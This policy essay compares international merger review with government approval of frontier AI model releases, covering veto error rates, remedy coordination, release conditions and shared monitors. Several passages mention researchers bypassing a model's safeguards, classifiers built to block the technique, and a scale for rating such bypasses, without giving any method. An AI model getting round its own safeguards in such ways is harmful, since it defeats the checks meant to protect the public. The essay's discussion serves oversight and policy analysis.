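In their 2018 study, Breinlich and colleagues simulated mergers in 156 manufacturing industries in the United States and Canada. Giving each country a veto over the other's mergers reduced the benefits to consumers by about $230 million. A joint authority that weighed all North American consumers equally increased them by about $1 billion, although Canadians lost about $86 million because the larger American market dominated its decisions. These figures depend on strong assumptions about which companies merge and how much they save, and the economists call this part of their work exploratory. The simulation supports the main result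 of the simple calculation, that adding vetoes tends to stop too many good deals, but for a different reason.

### When one approval is enough

A developer that runs a frontier model on its own computers can offer accounts in one country and not in another. A British regulator's decision to block the model would therefore not prevent its release in the United States.

A government deciding whether to approve a frontier AI model has more freedom than a competition authority reviewing a merger, but less protection. Someone using the model in a country that approved it can attack a hospital in a country that refused it, so for harms that cross borders in this way, the most lenient authority decides for everyone.

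If the same five authorities review a harmful model and one approval is enough to expose all five countries, the model stays off the market only if every authority blocks it. The chance that it gets out is 1 − (1 − b)<sup>n</sup>, or 83.2%, compared with 0.24% in the earlier case, even though the authorities are just as competent. To match the 30% rate of a single reviewer, each of the five would have to cut its rate of wrongful approvals from 30% to about 7%.

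Under this rule, all five authorities would block the same harmless model only about once in three million cases, though each country would still block 5% of harmless models. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) draws the same contrast for two reviewers. If either can approve a project, more bad projects get through, and if both must approve it, they reject more good ones.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, reach the same formula in a different way. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risk is too great, and one goes ahead. Nobody acts selfishly, but the most optimistic country decides for all, and the more countries there are, the more likely it is to be mistaken.

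They advise each country in such a group to ask what follows if all the others disagree with it. In one of their calculations, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but each member of a group of four should wait for an estimate of at least 1, which is one standard deviation higher. A reviewer of a model whose harms cross borders should likewise want stronger evidence of safety than if it were the only reviewer. Dryden and Dubowitz give competition authorities the opposite advice, to be more cautious before prohibiting a merger, because the strictest authority decides in merger review.

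The 83.2% figure also assumes that all five governments review the model and can block it. A government that reviews nothing lets every harmful model through, so its b is 100%. If the developer can release a harmful model in one such country, it gets out whatever the other four decide. AISI would currently have the same effect, however good its tests are, because it cannot stop a release.

Open-weight models are an even harder case, because a model released in one country becomes available in all the others. Even a government that only wants to protect its own users therefore depends on what the most lenient authority decides.

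### When the home government can stop a release everywhere

The government of the country where a developer is based has more power than the others because it can give orders to the company itself. The American export control order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of the company's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch the models off for every customer, including Americans, to comply. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review.

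If the home government reviews every model and can stop a release everywhere, its error rates largely determine the result. In the illustration, it stops 5% of harmless models and lets through 30% of harmful ones, which is far better than letting through 83.2%, but everyone now relies on a single reviewer. Other governments can keep an approved model off their own markets, but they cannot undo an approval that exposes them to attacks from abroad. They also cannot obtain a harmless model that the home government has blocked. The home government's role resembles that of a lead authority, which reviews a case on behalf of several countries, but the other countries have not appointed it.

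The survey by Breinlich and colleagues finds that where countries have no veto over foreign mergers, the home authority can make two kinds of error, even if it judges its own country's interests perfectly. It approves some deals that help its own country a little and hurt others a lot, and it blocks some that would hurt its own country a little and help others a lot. A home government that reviewed an AI model only for risks to its own hospitals and power stations could make the same errors.

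A home government's control also extends only to its own developers. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each government reviews only its own company's model. The ability gets out if either government approves its model, so the more lenient government's decision again prevails. If each government has a 30% chance of wrongly approving its model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out is 51%.

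### When authorities make the same mistakes

The assumption that authorities err independently is convenient but unrealistic. Authorities that share documents and test results, or rely on the same outside experts, will tend to be right or wrong together. Sharing should also make each more accurate, because one may notice something another missed. Dryden and Dubowitz note that cooperation should reduce errors but can also lead the authorities to lose some useful independent thinking.

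In the extreme case where all five authorities always reach the same decision, five reviews are no better than one, and it does not matter whose decision prevails. The table shows this case once with the original error rates and once with both rates halved to reflect the assumption that shared evidence makes every authority more accurate.

| Who decides | Outcome | Independent errors | Identical errors | Identical errors, half as frequent |
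| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The strictest authority | Harmless case stopped everywhere | 22.6% | 5% | 2.5% |
| | Harmful case gets through | 0.24% | 30% | 15% |
| The most lenient authority | Harmless case stopped everywhere | Almost never | 5% | 2.5% |
| | Harmful case gets through | 83.2% | 30% | 15% |
| The home government | Harmless case stopped everywhere | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| | Harmful case gets through | 30% | 30% | 15% |

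When merger authorities agree completely, far fewer harmless deals fail, but the approval rate for harmful deals rises from 0.24% to 15%, even though each authority has become twice as accurate. The old system caught nearly all harmful deals because five authorities reviewed each one separately and any of them could block it.

For models whose harms cross borders, sharing evidence reduces each authority's mistakes and makes it less likely that one of the five will be more lenient than the rest. Harmful releases fall from 83.2% to 15%. On these assumptions, governments have a stronger safety case for sharing evidence about such models than competition authorities have for sharing it about mergers.

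Real authorities fall between the two extremes. But adding a sixth or seventh reviewer who thinks the same way would not reduce the last 15%. If all the reviewers use the same test for biological skills and it misses a dangerous ability, they will all approve the model with confidence. Reviewers can guard against this by running some tests of their own design before they compare results.

### Harms that stay local and harms that spread

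How much a government should worry about other governments' decisions depends on what kind of harm a model might do. Some harms mostly affect people in the country where the model is used, such as bad advice about Polish tax law or screening of job applicants that breaks British discrimination law. Others can reach a country from anywhere, such as a cyberattack or a disease that someone made with a model's help.

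The next table covers one country other than the developer's home, with the original error rates and independent errors. A local harm reaches that country only if the model is on sale there, but a harm that spreads reaches it if the model is on sale in any of the five countries.

| Who can stop the model? | Chance that a harmful model does local harm | Chance that a harmful model does harm from abroad or at home | Chance that the country goes without a harmless model |
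| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each country, for itself only | 30% | 83.2% | 5% |
| Each country for itself, and the home government everywhere | 9% | 30% | 9.8% |
| Every country, everywhere | 0.24% | 0.24% | 22.6% |

When each country decides for itself, and one harmful model in ten can do harm that spreads, the overall chance of harm is about 35%, not much higher than the 30% for purely local harms. If half of the harmful models can do harm that spreads, it is about 57%. These averages count every harm equally, but a pandemic would be far worse than many cases of bad tax advice. Harms that spread may therefore deserve most of the attention even if few models can cause them.

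A country that wants more protection from local harms can review models more strictly, and only its own residents lose access to the harmless models it blocks by mistake. Stricter review protects it much less from harms that spread across borders. Even if one of the five authorities never made a mistake, at least one of the other four would still approve a harmful model 76% of the time. A government therefore has good reason to want a say in its neighbours' decisions.

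Simulations of North American mergers by Breinlich and colleagues show a similar pattern. At 2002 trade costs, the usual conflict was that one country blocked mergers that would have helped consumers in the other. Once trade costs fell by about 30%, the main problem was that each country approved mergers that hurt its neighbour. With trade costs cut in half, a mutual veto gained Canadian consumers more than $3 billion and cost Americans less than $160 million. The simulations cover manufactured goods, so applying them to AI is an inference. But a cyberattack crosses a border at almost no cost, so for that kind of harm, governments are probably closer to the case where a veto is valuable.

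Many frontier models will carry risks both of local harm and of attacks from abroad. A country that refuses such a model after others have approved it protects itself from the local harms, but it loses the model's benefits and remains exposed to the attacks. Its security teams may also have to defend against the model without being able to use it. The first approval therefore weakens every other government's reason to refuse.

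## Coordinating the conditions of approval

When several authorities approve the same merger subject to conditions, the companies must meet all of them. Suppose two merging companies each supply the world with heart valves from a single factory, one of which is in Germany. One authority approves the merger on condition that they sell the German factory, and another on condition that they keep running it for ten years. Either condition might be sensible alone, but the companies cannot meet both.

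### How authorities make remedies compatible

Companies often start by offering every authority the same worldwide package of remedies, which each authority can then adjust to its own market. García Pabón and Hogg draw on ICN guidance to describe what officials need to agree on with one another.

The competition authorities begin with the type of remedy and its scope. If they want a sale, they have to agree which factories, brands and staff it includes, and whether the seller must help the new owner for a time, for instance by supplying raw materials. They also warn each other of likely problems, such as a business too weak to survive alone or a shortage of possible buyers.

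The authorities then market test the proposal, which means asking customers and competitors whether it would work. If they do this together, they can ask everyone the same questions and find out early whether a remedy acceptable in one country would fail in another.

Choosing a buyer is often the hardest part. The buyer needs money and experience, and the purchase must not create a new competition problem. A company new to Canada may already lead the market in Japan, so one authority's ideal buyer can be unacceptable to another.

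Many remedies also need a monitoring trustee, an independent person or firm that checks whether the companies keep their promises and reports to the authority. If several authorities appoint the same trustee, they work from the same information. When United Technologies bought the aerospace company Goodrich in 2012, the Commission and the DOJ cooperated on appointing a monitoring trustee and jointly approved the manager who kept certain businesses separate until their sale. If authorities appoint different trustees, the trustees can at least talk to each other.

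Finally, the authorities need a common schedule. Otherwise the companies might have to sell a factory to one authority's preferred buyer before another authority has approved that buyer.

Most of these discussions need a confidentiality waiver, which may partly explain why many authorities never hold them. In the 2019 OECD and ICN survey, 40% of respondents said they never coordinated remedies or sanctions in merger cases, though some of them probably had few cross-border mergers that needed a remedy.

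Under the OECD's 2025 recommendation, authorities should cooperate on carrying out remedies as well as designing them. They should accept only remedies they can monitor effectively, and should consider checking afterwards whether these worked.

### Praxair and Linde: one buyer for the Americas

In 2017 Praxair and Linde, two makers of industrial and medical gases, announced a merger. They operated in more than 100 jurisdictions and notified competition authorities of the deal in more than 20.

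The authorities defined the markets differently. Colombia's authority treated every market as national, while the Canadian and American authorities treated some as local or regional. The merger's effects also varied by country. In some countries the two companies made different gases and hardly competed, but in the United States the merger would have created monopolies in some products.

For the Americas, the companies offered to sell assets in Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia and the United States. In some of these countries they offered everything one of the two companies owned. The authorities made sure a single buyer took the whole package, so that the merged company would face a competitor big enough to put pressure on it. They also appointed the same monitoring trustee.

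Some authorities needed more than the common package. Chile's authority was concerned about carbon dioxide that Praxair produced abroad, which a sale of Chilean assets would not affect. The companies therefore added a contract to supply the buyer with carbon dioxide on terms equivalent to those Praxair's own Chilean business received. In the United States, they sold assets in nine product markets to four buyers, including the buyer for the Americas.

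Authorities in Colombia and Korea later told the OECD and ICN that cooperation had helped them with this case. They have some reason to praise their own work, but the remedies support their account. The authorities had to agree only on who would buy the assets and who would check the sale, not on how to define a market or how serious the harm was. Chile could also add its contract without affecting anyone else's remedy.

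An authority has fewer options when the merging companies have no factories in its country. When the Turkish cement maker Çimsa bought a white cement business from Cemex, all the assets were in Spain. Spain's authority required the sale of some of them, but this did not help Israel, which imported all its white cement. Israel's authority required the companies to reach an agreement with a new supplier that could import at least as much cement as before.

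### When authorities cannot agree on one remedy

In 2015 Zimmer bought Biomet, another maker of artificial joints. The American, European and Japanese authorities broadly agreed on the merger's effects but could not find one buyer that suited them all, so they made separate agreements for the sale of assets in each jurisdiction. This was less tidy than the Praxair solution, and a buyer that owns a product line in only one region may be a weaker competitor. But the remedies didn't conflict, because the companies could divide the assets by territory.

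Coordination helped less in the K-Y case, because New Zealand's law ruled out the licence that satisfied the CMA. Officials can coordinate only remedies that all of them have the power to accept.

The Korean authority's provisional approval of the Korean Air and Asiana merger dealt with a different problem, which was that other authorities might ask for more later. In February 2022 the Korean authority required the airlines to give up airport slots and traffic rights on certain routes for ten years, and to keep promises about their conduct until they had done so. It also held four rounds of talks with Korea's aviation authority, which would have to help carry out the transfers.

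The later decisions mostly built on the Korean one. China's authority required Korean Air to give up five of the same slots and four others on routes that mattered to China. Britain's CMA accepted slot transfers between London and Seoul. Japan's authority asked for similar remedies and the sale of Asiana's cargo business, and the Commission's remedies covered both cargo and passenger routes. An airline that gives up slots for one authority can give up more for another, so these demands did not conflict. Korean Air completed the purchase in December 2024, almost three years after the Korean decision.

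### Conditions for releasing a model

A government that is worried about a frontier model can likewise ask for release conditions, which limit how the developer releases it. Five are common or easy to imagine:

- safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block them
- access limited to vetted users
- a staged release, to a few customers at first and to everyone later
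- monitoring of how customers use the model
- reporting of serious incidents and misuse to the government

The closest thing to a written merger remedy came at the end of the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision to lift them. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could restrict the models again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

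The settlement also included safeguards. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the more heavily protected of the two models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

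### Who set the terms for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models under looser, less formal conditions. The company had been showing them to the government for about a month when the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

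On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) understated the government's role by calling them trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, and that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described this customer-by-customer approval in a memo to staff. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names and the government gave feedback.

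CAISI (now CAISSI) then ran further tests. Mitchell reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The models became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration. It is unclear what these changes were.

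A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, telling Mitchell that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases. This accurately describes the executive order, but in practice the White House asked for the limited release and the government vetted the customers, while OpenAI proposed the names and designed the safeguards.

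Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan object that a system without published criteria or a right of appeal lets the government favour some companies over others. Such a system also makes it difficult for countries to coordinate. A merger authority can usually tell a foreign colleague which remedy it wants and who will check it. But a British or European official who wanted to match the American conditions for GPT-5.6 had no public text to work from, and might have needed to ask at least three American offices.

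### Why authorities prefer a sale to a promise

Nearly all release conditions are behavioural, the kind of remedy that merger authorities trust least. Once a company has sold a factory to a competitor, the competitor runs it in its own interest and the authority can largely stop watching. A company that has only promised to supply the competitor fairly still gains from breaking that promise. It can deliver late or keep the best products for itself, and outside officials have to detect this for years while the market changes. The CMA had similar doubts about Microsoft's ten-year licensing promise for Activision's games.

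A promise is more likely to be kept when someone has a strong reason to complain if it is broken. The buyer of Praxair's Chilean business would notice at once if its carbon dioxide did not arrive. Safeguards on a model lack this check, because customers complain when a safeguard blocks too much, but people who want to misuse the model will not report that it blocks too little. Anthropic, for example, expected the wide safety margin on Fable 5 to frustrate users. Although developers do not profit from cyberattacks, they have a commercial reason to loosen safeguards over time.

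The nearest thing to a structural remedy would be a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Fable 5 still has the ability to attack software, because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep most people from using that ability. For some risks, a developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data. This would be much harder for cyberattacks, because a model that is good at repairing software has to be good at finding its flaws.

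In some ways, however, governments can supervise a developer's promise more easily than a merging company's. A government with access to the model can test the safeguards whenever it likes. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. Officials also do not have to predict a market ten years ahead, because developers replace their models within months. But each replacement needs a fresh check, and the value of a promise about "future models" depends on those checks.

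### Which release conditions fit together

The merger cases suggest a rough test for whether different governments' release conditions are compatible, although applying it to AI is an inference. Conditions are compatible if a developer can satisfy one government by doing more than another requires, as Korean Air could by giving up more airport slots. They conflict if one government requires what another forbids.

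| Condition | How several governments could combine it | Where it could conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | Apply the strictest version everywhere, or vary it by country | One government wants a use blocked that another wants its security teams to have |
| Vetted users | Each government vets organisations in its own country | The home government bars foreign users |
| Staged release | Agree on dates for each stage | Two governments both insist on going first |
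| Monitoring | Keep one set of records that meets every government's needs | One country's law forbids keeping or sharing data that another demands |
| Incident reporting | Send one standard report to all of them | One government wants a weakness kept secret until its own systems are safe |

In early June 2026 Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later because of the American export controls, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU then depended on Anthropic's offer, but since August the Commission has been able to require access to a model for an evaluation under the AI Act. If it did so while an American order barred foreign nationals from using the model, the developer could not obey both and keep selling the model in Europe. Conner lists as an open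 question whether the unpublished American framework also prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Even compatible conditions can have effects abroad. The classifier that Anthropic built with the American government also blocks harmless requests from programmers in Warsaw or Nairobi, whose governments had no part in the decision. A worldwide merger remedy can likewise affect other countries, which is one reason authorities discuss remedies before companies commit to them.

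Governments could limit this problem by copying the Praxair arrangement of a common package with local additions. They would agree on one set of safeguards for the public version of a model, and each would name the hospitals, banks and security firms in its own country that could use a less restricted version. Governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 summit in June, though Chatham House warns that it could widen the gap between countries with access and those without.

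Such a scheme would work much better if governments accepted each other's lists. If every user needed approval from three governments, and each independently rejected 10% of applicants, about 27% would fail. If each government vetted only its own organisations, 10% would fail, but each government would depend on the others to keep criminals and spies off their lists. The American government is unlikely to accept relying on every other country in this way.

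### Whether governments could share a monitor

A common monitor for a frontier model could be an independent firm that the developer pays and several governments approve, like a monitoring trustee in a merger case. It could check that the model on sale has the same safeguards the governments tested, measure how often those safeguards fail against a fixed set of attacks, compare the list of vetted users with the accounts, and confirm that the developer reported incidents on time. Every government would get the same report.

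Monitoring a model would be harder than supervising the sale of a gas plant, which ends when the buyer takes over, because the monitor would have to start again with each important update. The monitor also could not repeat all of the developer's testing. OpenAI, for example, used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. A monitor would have to inspect the records of such tests and repeat a sample.

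A monitor would also need the home government's cooperation. As Tech Policy Press points out, OpenAI and Anthropic typically run their models on servers in the United States and give customers abroad only access to them. The June export control order would have cut off a monitor's British or French staff when their governments most wanted to know what was wrong. The American government would have to exempt the monitor from such orders in advance, or let its American staff report to foreign governments while an order was in force.

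Governments would then need to agree on how to interpret the reports. When Anthropic examined the Amazon technique, it found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem was small, but other testers could check these results. If its account is right, the dispute was mostly about how serious the bypass was, and a monitor that only reported the bypass would not have settled it.

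Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of ways around a model's safeguards. The current proposal uses four criteria: how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Governments could use such a scale to set common conditions, such as requiring developers to report any method above a certain score to every participating government within a day. Governments should help write the scale, however, because developers would otherwise set the standard for judging their own products.

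A shared monitor that checked the safeguards on public versions and the timing of incident reports seems feasible, since both can be described without revealing much that is secret. Governments would probably keep classified tests and intelligence about attackers to themselves. If they could not agree on one monitor, they could follow the merger practice of appointing separate ones that communicate. For example, CAISSI and AISI could each run the same attacks on a model every month and compare results. They would still need the developer's permission, because a company like OpenAI, which reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its safeguards, could mistake the testers for attackers.

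## Relying on another authority's review

Authorities that coordinate their remedies still each carry out a full review. An authority can avoid much of that work by relying on what another has done, but it gives up some control. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one in which the authority gives up the least control.

| Arrangement | How it works | Who decides for the relying country? |
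| --- | --- | --- |
| Comity | An authority takes another state's interests into account when it applies its own law | Its own authority |
| Deference | An authority relies on another's review or remedy in a particular case instead of acting itself | Its own authority, which can still step in |
| Lead authority | One authority conducts or coordinates a review for several | Its own authority if the lead only makes recommendations; otherwise the lead |
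| Mutual recognition | Countries agree in advance to accept each other's findings or approvals | The foreign authority, within the terms of the agreement |
| Single supranational reviewer | One body reviews cases for all its member countries | The common body |

### Comity: Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, another American aircraft maker. The FTC cleared the deal because it thought McDonnell Douglas had become too weak to put real pressure on its rivals. The European Commission, however, expected the purchase to make Boeing even more dominant in large passenger aircraft.

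McDonnell Douglas also made fighter jets, and the American government told the Commission that the deal affected important US defence interests. According to *International cooperation in merger cases as a tool for effective enforcement* (2015), a paper by the United Nations' trade and development body (UNCTAD), the Commission took these concerns into account as far as EU law allowed. It approved the merger on several conditions but did not make the companies sell a business.

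It is hard to know how much the American concerns changed the result. The two authorities had exchanged all the notices and held the consultations that a 1991 EU-US agreement provided for, but they still interpreted the evidence differently. The Commission listened to the American government but kept its own theory of harm and its power to prohibit the deal.

### Deference: Dow and DuPont

More than 20 competition authorities reviewed the 2017 merger of Dow Chemical and DuPont, two American companies that developed pesticides. The authorities in the EU, Canada and China feared that the merged company would do less research into new products. García Pabón and Hogg report that these authorities made the companies sell almost all of DuPont's global research and development business. The American, Brazilian and Colombian authorities did not pursue this concern.

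Chile and Australia relied on the worldwide remedy. Chile's authority did not assess innovation, because the companies made no decisions about research there, but it approved the merger on condition that the companies kept the promises they had made to the Commission. Australia's authority did not oppose the merger because it thought the worldwide asset sales were enough to protect competition and innovation.

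The difference would have mattered if the companies had broken their promises. Chile had made the European commitments a condition of its own approval, so it could have acted on a breach itself. Australia does not seem to have attached a condition, so it would have depended mainly on the Commission to act. Australia had been more careful in 2010, when Agilent bought Varian, another maker of laboratory instruments. Its authority required the companies to promise it directly that they would comply with the Commission's remedies. Those remedies also preserved competition in Australia, because the firms buying the divested businesses already had ways to distribute the products there.

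Large authorities defer too. When Cisco bought the videoconferencing company Tandberg in 2010, the DOJ cleared the deal and cited the commitments the companies had made to the Commission. Canada's authority cleared United Technologies' purchase of Goodrich because the remedies negotiated elsewhere appeared to deal with the likely harm in Canada.

Deference worked in these cases because the remedies had effects well beyond the country that negotiated them. It would have failed in the Çimsa cement case, where selling factories in Spain did not help buyers in Israel. It also matters which authority a country relies on. If Chile had relied on the American review of Dow and DuPont instead of the European one, it would have had no remedy for the loss of research.

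Deference lets some authorities use the result of an investigation that another authority paid for. Some people regard this as free-riding, but a 2011 OECD discussion cited by García Pabón and Hogg rejected that criticism because deference saves money for both the authorities and the companies. That seems right as long as some authority investigates. If the Commission, Canada and China had also waited for others, nobody would have examined the merger's effect on research.

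### The CMA's "wait and see" policy

In 2025, Britain's CMA began to defer to other authorities' reviews of worldwide deals, after the government asked it to put more weight on growth and investment. It set out how this works in guidance published that October (CMA, 2025).

Because notification is voluntary in Britain, CMA staff look for mergers that companies have not notified, and a committee meets weekly to decide which to investigate. Companies that don't plan to notify can send a briefing paper of up to five pages. It may explain which foreign authorities are reviewing the deal and whether the remedies expected from them would also prevent harm in Britain.

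The CMA may wait if the merger concerns only markets that are worldwide or at least wider than the UK. It uses this approach for deals that might otherwise justify an in-depth investigation, so it relies on foreign authorities in cases that could be serious. The companies have to keep it informed and sign confidentiality waivers, and the CMA says it is unlikely to accept changes to its standard form.

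If the other authorities clear the deal unconditionally, the CMA generally expects to do nothing. But it can open its own investigation until four months after the companies have completed the merger and made it public. It is more likely to do so if a foreign remedy doesn't cover the UK, or if nobody will monitor the remedy there. The investigation would cover the whole merger, including any markets limited to the UK.

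The policy would not have helped Getty and Shutterstock, because the guidance applies only to mergers that concern "exclusively" global or other wide markets, and their deal also affected a British market.

The CMA appears to have formally used the policy in only a few cases, and the guidance names only one, which predates the guidance itself. IAG, the owner of British Airways, wanted to buy the Spanish airline Air Europa. The CMA waited at first because it understood that any remedies agreed with the Commission would cover the UK. It called the deal in when it became clear that those remedies would not solve the British problems. IAG gave up the purchase in August 2024. Outsiders cannot easily count other cases, because the CMA has no duty to publish its reasons while it is still deciding whether to investigate.

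In its *UK Competition Update* (2026), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects the policy to reduce the CMA's caseload, but warns companies that a late intervention could disrupt their timetable for closing a deal. Companies that want certainty can notify the CMA and ask for a formal investigation. The policy also gives them a new reason to sign waivers.

### Small jurisdictions

The CMA could carry out the reviews itself, but an authority with only a handful of merger officials may have to rely on others. The smaller authority gets much of the benefit of an expensive foreign investigation by making a few telephone calls, but it may also have to accept a remedy that others designed for their own markets.

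Suppose two makers of hospital scanners merge, and the Commission makes them sell a factory to a new competitor. The sale restores competition in Europe, but the buyer has no dealers or repair staff in a small island country, so hospitals there still lose one of their suppliers. The island's authority could ask for a modest addition, such as a five-year contract with a local dealer. The companies would probably agree while they were still negotiating with the Commission. Once they had signed the sale and every large authority had approved it, they would have much less reason to reopen the terms, and they could threaten to leave the island.

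A small authority would therefore do well to rely on others for most of the analysis but join the discussion of remedies early, as Chile did in the Praxair case. García Pabón and Hogg also recommend that authorities keep some room to adapt a foreign remedy to local concerns.

### A lead authority

The DOJ and the FTC both enforce American merger law, so they agree which of them will investigate each deal, and the other stays out. This is a domestic version of a lead authority, and it is fairly easy for two agencies that apply the same law for the benefit of the same consumers.

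Academics have proposed two ways for countries to work through a lead authority. In the voluntary version, one authority would coordinate the others and perhaps draft a recommendation that took every country's interests into account. The others could choose whether to take part and could ignore the recommendation. In the mandatory version, the lead authority would decide the case for all the countries that had joined, based on the worldwide market, and no country could withdraw partway through.

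A lead authority could conduct one thorough investigation in place of 20 overlapping ones. It could also find effects that national reviews miss. For example, if a merger removes one of three worldwide suppliers, each national authority may see only a small change in its own country's imports, while the lead authority could assess the merger's effect on prices and investment everywhere.

Critics doubted that a lead authority would treat other countries' consumers and its own equally. They also expected the role to go mostly to the largest economies, which have the most experienced authorities. The other countries might then stop looking for local problems, because relying on the lead would take fewer resources.

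The voluntary version avoids the worst of these risks, since any country can still decide for itself. However, it adds little to what the Commission and the American agencies already do when they organise calls with other authorities. The mandatory version would save far more work, but it would require countries to trust the lead authority with decisions about their own consumers.

### Mutual recognition

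Merger law seems to have no real example of mutual recognition. If Japan agreed in advance to accept every merger that Canada approved, it would have to rely on Canada's judgement about Japanese customers whom Canadian officials had never studied.

Drug regulators rely on each other's work more narrowly. Since 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recognised the authorities of all EU member states as capable of inspecting factories that make human medicines, and the EU relies on American inspections in turn. The FDA first assessed each member state's inspectorate, and either side can still inspect a factory itself. The agreement covers only whether factories follow good manufacturing practice, and each side still decides which medicines to approve.

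For frontier models, one government could accept another's measurement of what a model can do but still decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. This division is more promising than accepting the other government's approval of the model.

### The EU's one-stop shop

EU member states have given up the most control over mergers. If the companies' turnover exceeds certain thresholds, the Commission alone reviews the deal, and national authorities cannot apply their own merger laws to it. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. Without it, two companies that sell throughout the EU could face more than 20 separate reviews.

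National authorities still handle many mergers. If each of the merging companies earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, the deal stays outside the Commission's jurisdiction. A national authority can also ask the Commission to transfer all or part of a case that affects a distinct market in its country. Companies can ask for their deal to be transferred to the Commission if it is below the EU thresholds but at least three member states could review it. The Commission then takes the case unless one of those states objects.

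The system depends on a treaty under which the member states accept EU law as binding in their own courts. The treaty let them adopt a single merger law, so the Commission applies the same test to a deal whether it mainly affects Spain or Sweden. The EU's courts hear challenges to the Commission's decisions, as in the GE case. The Commission must also consult a committee of national officials before it decides an in-depth case, although it does not have to follow their advice.

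The Commission first proposed a merger regulation in 1973, but governments adopted one only in December 1989, even though the treaty and the court were already in place. A 1987 court ruling had suggested that the Commission could police some mergers under its existing powers, which made clear rules more attractive.

COMESA, a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa, has had its own regional merger authority since 2013. Like the EU, COMESA has a treaty, common competition rules and a court. Countries outside the EU can therefore share a reviewer too, but both examples grew out of much broader economic integration.

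### Why there is no world merger authority

After the disputes over Boeing and GE, academics and policymakers proposed a single global authority. They usually wanted it to be part of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for trade between countries and settles disputes about them.

The WTO had some advantages. Its existing principle of non-discrimination between countries might have stopped the authority from favouring the merging companies' home country. It also had ways for one country to compensate another. Suppose a merger would save American consumers $300 million and cost Canadian consumers $50 million. Canada would want to block it, although the two countries together would gain $250 million. A common authority could approve the deal and arrange for the United States to make up Canada's loss, perhaps with a trade concession.

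Supporters also hoped to reduce the cost of many parallel reviews and the influence of the largest authorities, which could often decide a merger's outcome for every country. Small countries would have had a formal say instead of adapting to decisions made in Washington and Brussels.

Critics replied that governments outside a bloc like the EU would never agree to this. They also argued that a trade organisation was poorly equipped to regulate competition. A merger authority has to demand documents, question customers and predict prices, which is different from judging whether a tariff breaks an agreement. The WTO had a treaty but no common merger law, and companies had no court in which to challenge a prohibition, since only governments can bring WTO disputes.

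WTO members discussed competition policy from 1996 but dropped it from their trade negotiations in 2004. According to García Pabón and Hogg, the proposals for a world authority and a lead jurisdiction have made no progress in the past decade. Instead, governments created the ICN, signed more than 200 cooperation agreements and adopted OECD recommendations, and video calls and email made it easier to work together on individual cases. These measures did not solve every problem, but they made the rest tolerable enough that few governments wanted to give up their own powers to solve them.

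### The network of AI institutes

The closest equivalent to the ICN for frontier models is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name after a meeting in San Diego in 2025, when the UK took over as coordinator.

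China, home to the strongest open-weight models, is not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network also lacks the ICN's broad membership of developing countries. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed joint funding, which could pay for a secretariat and help poorer members take part in working groups.

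Members have run several joint testing exercises, including one in ten languages and one on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercises used models that were already available, so they helped members compare methods but did not inform any release decision. The joint British and American tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 were closer to a joint review, but only two members took part.

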